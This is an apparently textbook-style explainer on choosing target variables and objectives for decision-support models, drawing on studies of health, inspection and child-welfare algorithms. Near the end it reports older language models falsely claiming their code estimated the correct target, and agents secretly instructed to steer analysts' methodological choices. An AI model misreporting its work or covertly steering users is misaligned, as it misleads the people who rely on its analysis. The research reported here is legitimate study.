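# Specifying objectives for decision-support models

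## From a manager's goal to a model's target

A decision-support model is a statistical model whose predictions help an organisation choose which cases to act on. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Colleges use them to find students who may drop out, lenders to judge loan applications, and courts to decide whom to hold before trial. Managers want these decisions to lead to results such as fewer deaths, more graduates, and loans that borrowers repay. But developers can train a model only on recorded outcomes, which are seldom exactly the ones managers care about. Specifying a model's objective means deciding which recorded outcome it should predict and how its predictions should turn into action.

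Good predictions have not reliably led to good results. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence that predictive systems improve social outcomes as "slim or inconsistent at best". Some colleges that adopted dropout prediction reported clear gains in graduation, while some school districts found little or no effect. Part of the reason is that telling a doctor or a judge that a risk is 80 per cent changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and several steps lie between the manager's goal and that action.

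### The links in the chain

A city health department that can inspect only a few restaurants a week has to choose which ones. Its goal, meaning what it wants the choice to achieve whether or not anyone measures it, is for fewer people to fall ill from restaurant food. Illness is hard to trace to one kitchen, so the department's database instead holds the hygiene violations that inspectors wrote down. Developers therefore use violations as the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Violations are a proxy for illness, a measured quantity used in place of an unmeasured one.

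The trained model predicts each restaurant's chance of a violation, such as 60 per cent. A decision rule ("inspect the top 50") turns the predictions into a list. The rule is based on an objective function, the formula that scores how good a set of decisions is. In this case, it adds up the violations that inspectors can expect to find. Inspectors then work through the list, which may or may not reduce the number of sick diners. The process runs from goal to target variable, prediction, decision rule, action and result, and it can fail at any step.

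The target variable is a proxy for the manager's goal, and the two can differ. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender wants to know about "creditworthiness" but predicts missed loan payments. A court worries about crime but cannot observe all of it. The target variable may also leave out things that an inspection department cares about, such as the hours an inspection takes from a small owner, or deterrence, the violations that never happen because owners expect a visit. Each of these is an omitted payoff. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that research on decision support typically assumes the observed outcome captures the whole objective, with no omitted payoffs.

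The records can also mislead because past decisions shaped them. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have turned up for trial. If an inspector closes a filthy kitchen in March, the records will show that the restaurant made nobody ill in April. Decision dependence means that the recorded outcome does not show what would have happened without action. If decisions affect outcomes, a model that learned from old decisions cannot reliably estimate what a new one would bring. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) makes this point about prediction in courts and elsewhere.

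The prediction may also be poor, or staff may stop acting on it. The widely used Epic Sepsis Model had a reported AUC above 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) Raji and colleagues write that when outside researchers tested the model on hospital patients, it missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis and flagged too many who did not have it. Staff came to distrust the alerts and grew tired of them, so even a correct alert might not lead to a patient being saved.

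Even if the prediction is right and the inspector arrives on time, the visit may achieve little. A forecast of an outcome does not include the treatment effect, which is the difference that acting on a case makes to its outcome. In an example that Raji and colleagues borrow, a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everybody knows that umbrellas keep off rain. Nobody is that certain that an extra hour of student advising will help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting where every quantity is either true or false, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it.

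### Four restaurants, two inspections

An invented example shows how much the choice of target can matter. The department has time to inspect two of four restaurants. Every number in the table is exactly right, so prediction error does not affect the results.

| Restaurant | Chance of a violation | Illnesses if there is one | Share of illness an inspection prevents | Expected illnesses | Illnesses prevented |
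|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.30 | 12 | 0.2 | 3.60 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The expected number of illnesses is the chance of a violation times the number of illnesses it would cause, which for B is 0.30 × 12 = 3.6. Multiplying this by the share that an inspection prevents gives the number of illnesses prevented, 3.6 × 0.2 = 0.72. B's share might be only 0.2 because it serves raw shellfish, and an inspector who looks over the kitchen cannot tell a contaminated oyster from a clean one.

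Ranking restaurants by the chance of a violation sends the inspectors to A and C, where their visits prevent an average of 2.16 illnesses. Ranking by expected illness sends them to B and D, where they prevent 1.92. Ranking by illness prevented sends them to C and D, where they prevent 2.40. A department that changes its target from violations to expected illness therefore prevents fewer illnesses, even though the new target is closer to its goal.

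In the notation of Raji and colleagues, Y(0) is the outcome for a case without action, Y(1) is the outcome with it, and X is what the organisation knows about the case. Ranking by risk means ranking by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without action. Ranking by improvement means ranking by the expected difference between the two outcomes, which for illness is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. The department can estimate the risk from records of uninspected restaurants, if it has them. The difference is harder to estimate, because no restaurant is both inspected and not inspected in the same week. B belongs in the best pair if an inspection there prevents more than a third of its illness, but the department can't determine whether it does by testing how well the model predicts violations.

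Ranking by improvement is not automatically the right choice either. Many American jurisdictions allocate housing help by risk, using a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT that scores how likely a person is to return to homelessness within two years without extra support. Raji and colleagues accept that this reflects a value many people hold, protecting the worst-off, though limited resources may achieve more on average when they go to those who benefit most. They object that organisations often make this choice without discussing it, by adopting a tool that somebody else built.

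### Rewarding A, while hoping for B

Managers faced a version of this problem long before they had predictive models. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. In one example, the claims division of a large insurance company wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This mostly missed overpayments, because customers who received too much usually kept quiet. Clerks were also judged on the share of claims paid within two days, so writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguous claim would have hurt their results. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

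One cause Kerr lists is a fascination with "objective" criteria. He argues that simple, countable standards may work in highly predictable parts of an organisation, but elsewhere people start to pursue the standard instead of the goal. Another is visibility, since a university can count publications more easily than it can observe good teaching. Kerr also lists hypocrisy. Sometimes the people handing out rewards are getting the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public, which makes it harder to write down what the organisation wants.

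Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward system can be a sensible way to do it. This is a fair point about people, but it applies poorly to models. A police officer whose superiors reward arrests can still know that they hope for quiet streets, and can let a drunk teenager off with a lift home, whereas a model trained to predict arrests has no access to that goal.

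Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, applied Kerr's phrase about rewards to predictions. Their examples come from health care, where developers have used patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) see the same pattern in recommender systems, which predict clicks although their owners hope to learn what users prefer, and people can click mindlessly. Kerr's clerks changed their behaviour to suit the measure, whereas a model may predict its target accurately and still direct the organisation to the wrong cases. But Kerr's first piece of advice, to find out what the present system rewards, has a counterpart here, which is to find out which column of the database the model predicts.

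Michael Luca, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan addressed this worry in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article for executives, *Algorithms Need Managers, Too*. Melnick, who writes about the games business, summarises their reasoning. Algorithms optimise only the stated objective and leave out everything else, including needs that a human colleague would take for granted. Managers should therefore ask everyone involved to list their soft goals, the ones that are hard to measure, alongside the main objective. A bank might add that it feels obliged to lend in certain neighbourhoods. The designer can then build in the trade-offs, perhaps by predicting several outcomes and weighting each by its importance.

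The article also warns against short-sighted targets. An algorithm led one consumer-goods company to a product that sold very well at first, but many unhappy customers later returned it. Another summary, *How to manage algorithms* (2021), gives the example of shocking articles that win clicks but may lose readers' goodwill. Melnick also reports a success: by adding Yelp reviews to its data, Boston could keep its restaurant inspectors' performance the same with 40 per cent fewer of them. This is a claim about doing the existing job more cheaply, not about whether it was the right job.

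Listing goals helps partly because people at different levels of an organisation mean different things by "goal". *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, separates the goals of the organisation, the product, the users and the model, and shows how they can conflict. In its running example, a company licenses a legal chatbot to law firms that want new clients. If the chatbot gets better at answering legal questions, more visitors get their answer without hiring a lawyer, which pleases them but not the firms that pay for the chatbot. The chapter also mentions a hotel-booking service where, in many experiments, better models did not bring more bookings.

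### How teams arrive at a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give reason to doubt that the goals already exist to be listed before modelling starts, as the executives' advice seems to assume. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Each person was a "lead", and the project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

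People disagreed about what made a lead good. Some tied it to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team settled on financeability, meaning that a good lead for a dealer was a person that dealer would finance. To predict this, the data scientists needed dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them. The team used credit scores instead, though CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied by supplier. According to market analysis and common belief in the office, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the team tried to predict whether a person scored above 500. Too many people scored between 476 and 525, and the models that Alex, a data scientist, built to separate those above 500 from those below did at best slightly better than a coin flip. The company eventually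 halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure, he cited the difficulty of telling one kind of low score from another and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead.

Each substitution looked reasonable when the team made it, and each changed who would gain. Matching people to the dealers most likely to finance them would have repeated whatever preferences those dealers had shown before. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, even if some dealers had financed such people in the past. It might also have led dealers to consider customers they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is plainly fairer, and the team never explicitly debated which was fairer. The researchers chose this project because the negotiation was especially easy to see in it, but they report similar dynamics in several others at the company.

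Interviews with fifteen data scientists in health care and education point the same way. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked them how they had chosen target variables. The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the concept they care about) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the definition would transfer to another site. They accepted lower validity when the stakes seemed low or a fix elsewhere seemed to compensate. Several were much stricter about predictive performance, and one required an AUC of 0.7 before going ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to a single number, which is close to Kerr's "objective" criterion. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks. Still, if the habit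 is common, teams will tend to replace a valid target that they cannot predict well with a worse one that they can. A list of goals from the first meeting will help prevent this only if someone checks it each time the target changes.

### Five answers

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether a system matches "our" goals is too vague, and that we should ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. People try to close the gap between goal and target variable in five main ways.

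Some would choose a better outcome to predict, such as illness prevented instead of violations. Others would list every goal and give each a trade-off weight, a number for how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Others treat fairness as a constraint, a limit that decisions must respect regardless of the gain from breaking it. Some would let the people who live with the results, here diners, cooks and owners, choose the goals. Still others doubt that a formula should express the whole goal. They would leave part of it to inspectors who can override the model, or would not build the model at all.

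They disagree on three questions. Does targeting the riskiest restaurants make the others more careful, or does it teach them to expect no inspection? Can people say what they want clearly enough for anyone to put it into a formula? How can the owners of a written specification check that it matches what they want?

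## The case for predicting a better-chosen outcome

The most direct answer is to keep the model and change what it predicts. Supporters of this view say the model would estimate a probability, which anyone can later check against events, while the manager would judge how bad the outcome is and how much it is worth spending to avoid it. Managers who disagree about these values can then share a model, and a manager who changes her mind needs only a new cut-off. Supporters believe most of the failures described so far happened because developers predicted the wrong outcome, and that predicting a better one would fix them.

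### One model, two managers

Suppose a visit to a restaurant costs the health department c dollars, and correcting a violation is worth b dollars to it. If the restaurant has a violation with probability p, the visit brings in b with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth p × b. The department should go when p × b is greater than c. Dividing both sides by b gives the threshold rule:

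p > c / b

In words, act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the benefit.

In the earlier example, the chances of a violation were 0.60 for restaurant A, 0.30 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.20 for D. Suppose a visit costs one city $300, and the city values correcting a violation at $1,200. Its threshold is 0.25, so it inspects A, B and C. Another city has the same costs but values a correction at $750. Its threshold is 0.40, so it inspects A and C. Both cities can use the same four probabilities, even though they disagree about how bad violations are. If higher wages raise the cost of a visit in the first city to $500, its threshold rises to 0.42 and it stops inspecting B, but nobody has to retrain the model.

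The rule requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. Calibration means that about three in ten of the restaurants with a score of 0.30 have a violation. AUC does not test calibration. If a faulty model halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the city with a threshold of 0.40 would stop inspecting altogether.

Many organisations have a fixed number of places and fill them with the highest-scoring cases. Each visit then means giving up whatever the inspector could have achieved elsewhere that day. The cut-off depends on the size of the staff, so nobody has to state how bad a violation is. But ranking by p is still right only if correcting a violation is worth the same everywhere.

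### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

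The algorithm did not use race. Even so, at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how much this mattered. They swapped White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5 per cent is better read as a measure of the gap than as a result a new algorithm could achieve.

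The problem was the target variable. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost will therefore understate how ill Black patients are, and comparing predicted with actual costs would reveal almost nothing wrong.

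Cost was a defensible outcome to predict. Saving money is part of the programme's purpose, sicker people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms. The researchers tested the effect of this choice by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by each model.

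| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the models differ little in predictive performance. Each does reasonably well even on the outcomes it does not predict, so a team that compared them on performance might well have chosen the one with the most convenient data.

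Doctors did not make up the difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling people at random within each band of the original score would have given 18.3 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but had the model predict an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", where "label" means the target variable.

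This is the best evidence for choosing a better outcome, since changing the target fixed most of the problem without any new statistical technique. But the evidence only covers who gets a high score, and nobody measured whether the new index made patients healthier. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. If Black patients see doctors less, the count probably understates their illness too, though by less than cost does.

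### When more data makes the model worse

Sometimes nobody has recorded a better outcome, or collecting it would cost too much. If the model has to predict a proxy instead, a team can't assume that giving it more inputs will either help or do no harm, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows.

The paper's example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but has records only of arrests. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. Fewer offences lead to the same record where there are more police, so the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again next year,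 because the police are still there.

In an invented example, half the residents of each of two neighbourhoods have a 60 per cent chance of offending in any year, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. The police catch 90 per cent of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30 per cent in the second. A year without an arrest is stronger evidence of low risk in the first neighbourhood, because the police catch more offenders there. By Bayes' rule, a resident with no arrests last year has a 34 per cent chance of offending next year in the first neighbourhood and a 39 per cent chance in the second. Their chances of arrest are 31 per cent and 12 per cent. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore rank the first resident as the higher risk, although the second is more likely to offend. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, a model that uses past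 arrests alone will give both residents about a 20 per cent chance. That underestimates how likely each is to offend, but it at least doesn't rank the safer resident as the higher risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a model that uses inputs X to predict Y′, a proxy for the true outcome Y. They prove that leaving out an extra input Z will give a smaller average squared error in predicting Y if, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ and fall with Y, or the reverse. This version of the proof covers models in which Z enters linearly. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds. Adding Z can make predictions of Y worse when the proxy's errors follow a pattern, such as where the police patrol.

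They also tried this on the health-cost problem, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Both models predicted future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. A team choosing between the two models by how well they predicted cost would normally have kept the larger one.

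But nobody can work out how Z relates to Y without some record of Y. In a further test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 real felony cases from one American county and simulated the offending that the police never saw. Leaving out location improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed districts offend less than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people offend sufficiently more. A court cannot learn from arrest data which of these is true. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample if possible, and otherwise trying a range of plausible assumptions. This is sensible, but it means that even a team that has only a proxy needs a theory of how the proxy differs from the true outcome.

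### Outcomes that past decisions changed

A well-chosen outcome can still mislead if earlier decisions altered it. Workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, so they need to know how much danger a child is in if they do nothing. But investigations, and the services that followed them, may have made many of the children in their records safer. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, use this as one of their main examples of decision dependence, and measure the outcome by whether somebody refers the child to the hotline again within six months.

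Suppose the hotline receives 100 calls about families with an earlier report and 100 about new families. Workers investigate 60 of the families with an earlier report, and 6 of those come back within six months. Of the 40 they don't investigate, 20 come back, which brings the total to 26. They investigate none of the new families, and 30 come back. A model trained on every record will put the risk at 26 per cent for families with an earlier report and 30 per cent for new ones, and direct investigators to the new families. But half the families with an earlier report come back when nobody investigates them, and the model scores the group as lower risk because the investigations worked.

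In the notation introduced earlier, the model has learned E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever mixture of decisions workers used to make. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without action. Writing T = 0 for cases that workers left alone, the two are linked by

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

provided that certain conditions hold. The simplest procedure is to train only on the cases that workers left alone, which here gives 50 per cent. Another is to train on all the cases with the decision as an input, and then set the decision to "no action" when making predictions. A third gives each case left alone a weight of one divided by the chance that workers would leave such a case alone. That chance is 40 per cent for families with an earlier report, so each of the 40 counts two and a half times and together they stand in for the whole hundred.

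The equation depends on four assumptions, including these three. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of a case left alone is the outcome it would have without action. *No interference* means that acting on one case does not change the outcome of another. This fails if restaurant owners clean up because the inspector visited next door. *Overlap* means that workers left alone at least some cases of every kind. If the hotline investigates every call about a baby, it has no records of what happens to babies without an investigation.

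The most troublesome assumption is *conditional ignorability*, which means that among cases with the same recorded details, the decision was unrelated to how the case would have turned out. A hotline worker who hears a child crying in the background may investigate because of it without recording it. The families she doesn't investigate are then safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on them will understate the danger. The records alone cannot rule this out, so somebody has to ask the workers what they base their decisions on.

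The hospital study had the same problem, because the care programme might have improved patients' health, which the researchers used to judge the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

### Those at risk and those whom action helps

The hotline can use a good estimate of E[Y(0) | X] to identify which children would be in most danger without help, but not which of them an investigation would help. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

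The threshold rule makes the same assumption, because it treats the benefit b as equal for every case. The four restaurants differed in how many people a violation would make ill and in how much of that illness an inspection would prevent. If a visit costs $300 and the department values each illness prevented at $300, the threshold is 0.63 for A, 0.42 for B and C, and 0.17 for D. Restaurants C and D are then worth visiting and A and B are not, even though A is the most likely to have a violation (0.60) and D the least likely (0.20). Once b varies, the rule becomes "act when the expected treatment effect is worth more than the cost", and that effect depends on more than p.

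Businesses can estimate treatment effects fairly easily by choosing at random which customers receive an offer. Eva Ascarza, a marketing researcher, used two such experiments in *Retention Futility* (2018), one at a telecommunications company and one at a membership organisation. Firms usually send retention incentives to the customers most likely to leave. Ascarza found that these were not necessarily the customers whom the incentive persuaded to stay, and that choosing customers by their estimated response would have retained more of them. Presumably some customers have already decided to leave, and a discount is wasted on them.

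The result was milder for workplace inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had randomly chosen some workplaces to inspect. It estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9 per cent over the next five years. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. But it could have achieved nearly the same improvement by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. This would be expected if inspections prevent a roughly similar share of injuries at each workplace.

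The choice between predicting risk and predicting treatment effect matters most where the effect varies a lot from case to case. To find out whether it does, an organisation has to compare similar cases that it did and did not act on, ideally having chosen at random which ones to act on. Random choice is easy to accept for a discount but much harder to accept for a child-abuse investigation. Estimates of treatment effect are also noisier than estimates of risk. Where an organisation cannot run experiments, the risk if it takes no action may be the best target available.

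### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts increasingly ask a language model to write their modelling code, and some also let it choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston tested how well this works for decision dependence. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in three settings: the child-welfare hotline, a care-management programme like the one in the hospital study, and a job-training scheme. Each request described the task and the data columns and included ten example rows. Each request had seven versions, ranging from no guidance on method to a full specification. The researchers sent each version 30 times, for 9,240 responses in all.

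A response passed if its code used a procedure suited to estimating the outcome without action, such as training only on cases where no one acted. Another language model scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked samples by hand. The researcher and the scoring model agreed on 104 of the 105 responses from the newer models in the main sample.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
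|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six tested in August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer ones | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how the decision affects the outcome | Six tested in August 2026 | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain account of how the decision affects the outcome | Five newer ones | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six tested in August 2026 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
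| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could evidently do the statistics, because almost all their code was right when the request described in ordinary language how the intervention changes the outcome. Without that description, their code was usually wrong in child welfare and health care. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on job training because its dataset is well known in causal research, so they may have been trained on it.

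In many of the failures, the explanation described the problem but the code did not correct for it. With no guidance, this happened in 57 per cent of the newer models' child-welfare responses and 40 per cent of their health-care responses. Often the explanation included a warning that the predictions described risk under past decisions. Such a response is arguably defensible, because the code predicted the column specified in the request, and an analyst who reads the warning can still fix the model. The older models' false claims that their code estimated the right target are harder to defend. When the request included a plain description of the setting, about 8 per cent of the older models' responses contained a misleading claim, nearly always of this kind.

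Even when the models wrote correct code, they usually didn't state the assumptions behind it. When the request was simply to train on untreated cases, the newer models stated an assumption behind this procedure in 21 per cent of their correct responses, and the older ones in 2 per cent. An analyst could easily get the right code without learning that it depends on what hotline workers heard on the phone.

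The experiment is a limited guide to practice. The child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic, the researchers did not run the code, and they did not give the same requests to human analysts, who might also have failed. Decision dependence is also unusually easy to correct. In the health-care task, the outcome was cost, so a response could score full marks and still reproduce the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this and leave proxy outcomes for later work.

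There is some evidence that analysts tend to accept the outcome an AI agent proposes, though a careful analyst might catch a bad target. For the Anthropic report *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference. Fifty worked with the coding agent Claude Code and 11 chose to work without it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to favour one option, picked at random. The agent had to argue for it without distorting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it.

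One of the analysts' four choices was how to define the outcome, productivity, which they could measure by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. These are different goals, because a farm can raise its harvest per hectare by spending heavily on fertiliser. On this choice, 92 per cent of the analysts went with their agent's option. The average across all four choices was 86 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, Mediafax reports, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from.

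The agents had less influence on the final advice. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, against 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid, in *Studio Anthropic*, notes that this effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard in the main analysis (p = 0.069, on a one-sided test). The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and both options were sound, so following the agent was not a mistake. The study suggests that when two outcomes are both defensible, as cost and health were at the hospital, the agent's preference may determine which goal the organisation pursues without anyone having decided it. It doesn't show that experts would accept an invalid target.

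### Several goals, one outcome

All of this advice is about finding a single right outcome to predict. Critics object that managers seldom have only one goal, so any single outcome omits some payoffs, such as a small owner's time or the equal treatment of neighbourhoods. Predicting one goal more accurately does not help with the others. A judge deciding on bail, for example, cares about more than whether the defendant turns up, so a study of bail in New York also checked its results against other outcomes.

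Supporters can reply that the predicted outcome was never meant to cover every goal. The threshold can account for some of them. If every inspection takes three hours of the owner's time, the department can add those hours to c without changing the model. When the effect on a goal varies from case to case, a separate model can predict it, so that a manager sees one prediction for illness prevented and another for disruption to the owner. Each prediction is still a factual claim that somebody can test, and the manager still decides how much each goal matters.

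This answers the part of the objection that concerns prediction, but the manager now has two numbers for each restaurant and only one inspector to send. Obermeyer and the manufacturer had the same problem when they replaced cost with an index of health and cost, because someone had to decide how much each would count. The department also has to decide how many hours of a small-restaurant owner's time it would give up to prevent one case of food poisoning.

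## The case for writing down every goal and weighting it

Decision analysts want the health department to decide in advance how many hours of a restaurant owner's time it would give up to prevent one case of food poisoning. Decision analysis is the study of choices in which each option does better on some goals and worse on others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote its standard text, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Supporters argue that a department makes this kind of trade every time it picks one restaurant over another, even if nobody has said how many hours preventing a case is worth. If somebody writes that number down, every inspector can apply the same one, and people who think it is wrong can propose another.

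### Ends, means and measures

The first step is to separate ends, which the organisation wants for their own sake, from means, which it wants because they lead to ends. A food safety department might list inspections completed, violations corrected and illnesses prevented. Managers asked why inspections matter will say that inspections get violations corrected, which keeps people from falling ill, so only preventing illness is an end. A score that included all three would count the same benefit several times and would favour many quick visits to kitchens with trivial faults.

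The mistake can be much more serious for a system that acts repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate stage or go on to its real goal. The goal carries a large reward, but after reaching it the agent has to wait a very long time for another chance. If the designers attach even a small reward to the intermediate stage, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there permanently, because a small reward at every step adds up to more than a large one that rarely comes. The example is deliberately extreme. The harm would be smaller for a department that scores a few policies once, but its ranking would still be distorted.

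Next, each end needs a measure. Illness and cost have obvious ones. Equal treatment does not, so the department might use the gap between inspection rates in its best-covered and worst-covered districts. The last step is to combine the measures, usually with an additive value model:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is a policy's result on the first goal, v₁ converts that result to a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the trade-off weight. The weights add up to 1.

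With three or more goals, the formula is valid only under mutual preferential independence, which means that the manager's preferences among results on any subset of the goals don't depend on how well the policy does on the others. Suppose a manager measures illnesses prevented in the north, illnesses prevented in the south, and cost. When the department prevents 60 illnesses in the south, she would spend an extra $50,000 to raise the north from 40 to 60, because she dislikes neglecting a district. When it prevents only 40 in the south, she would keep the money. No additive formula fits these preferences, because going from 40 to 60 in the north always adds the same amount to V, and spending the $50,000 from the same starting budget always subtracts the same amount, whatever happens in the south. The condition failed because she left one of her goals, equal treatment, off the list. She can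 fix this by measuring the total number of illnesses prevented and the gap between the districts.

An additive score requires a stricter condition when results are uncertain. Suppose one coin flip decides whether both districts do well or both do badly, and another decides which one of them does well. Each district has the same chance of doing well under either flip, so an additive score rates the two flips equally. But a manager who cares about a bad year for the whole city, or about one district losing out, may prefer one flip to the other.

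### Three policies, two sets of weights

The table compares three invented inspection policies. The figures in brackets show each result on a scale from 0 (the worst of the three) to 1 (the best).

| Policy | Illnesses averted | Cost | Gap between districts | Score at 50/20/30 | Score at 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 (1.0) | $500,000 (0.0) | 12 points (0.0) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Y | 80 (0.5) | $300,000 (0.8) | 6 points (0.6) | 0.59 | 0.58 |
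| Z | 60 (0.0) | $250,000 (1.0) | 2 points (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

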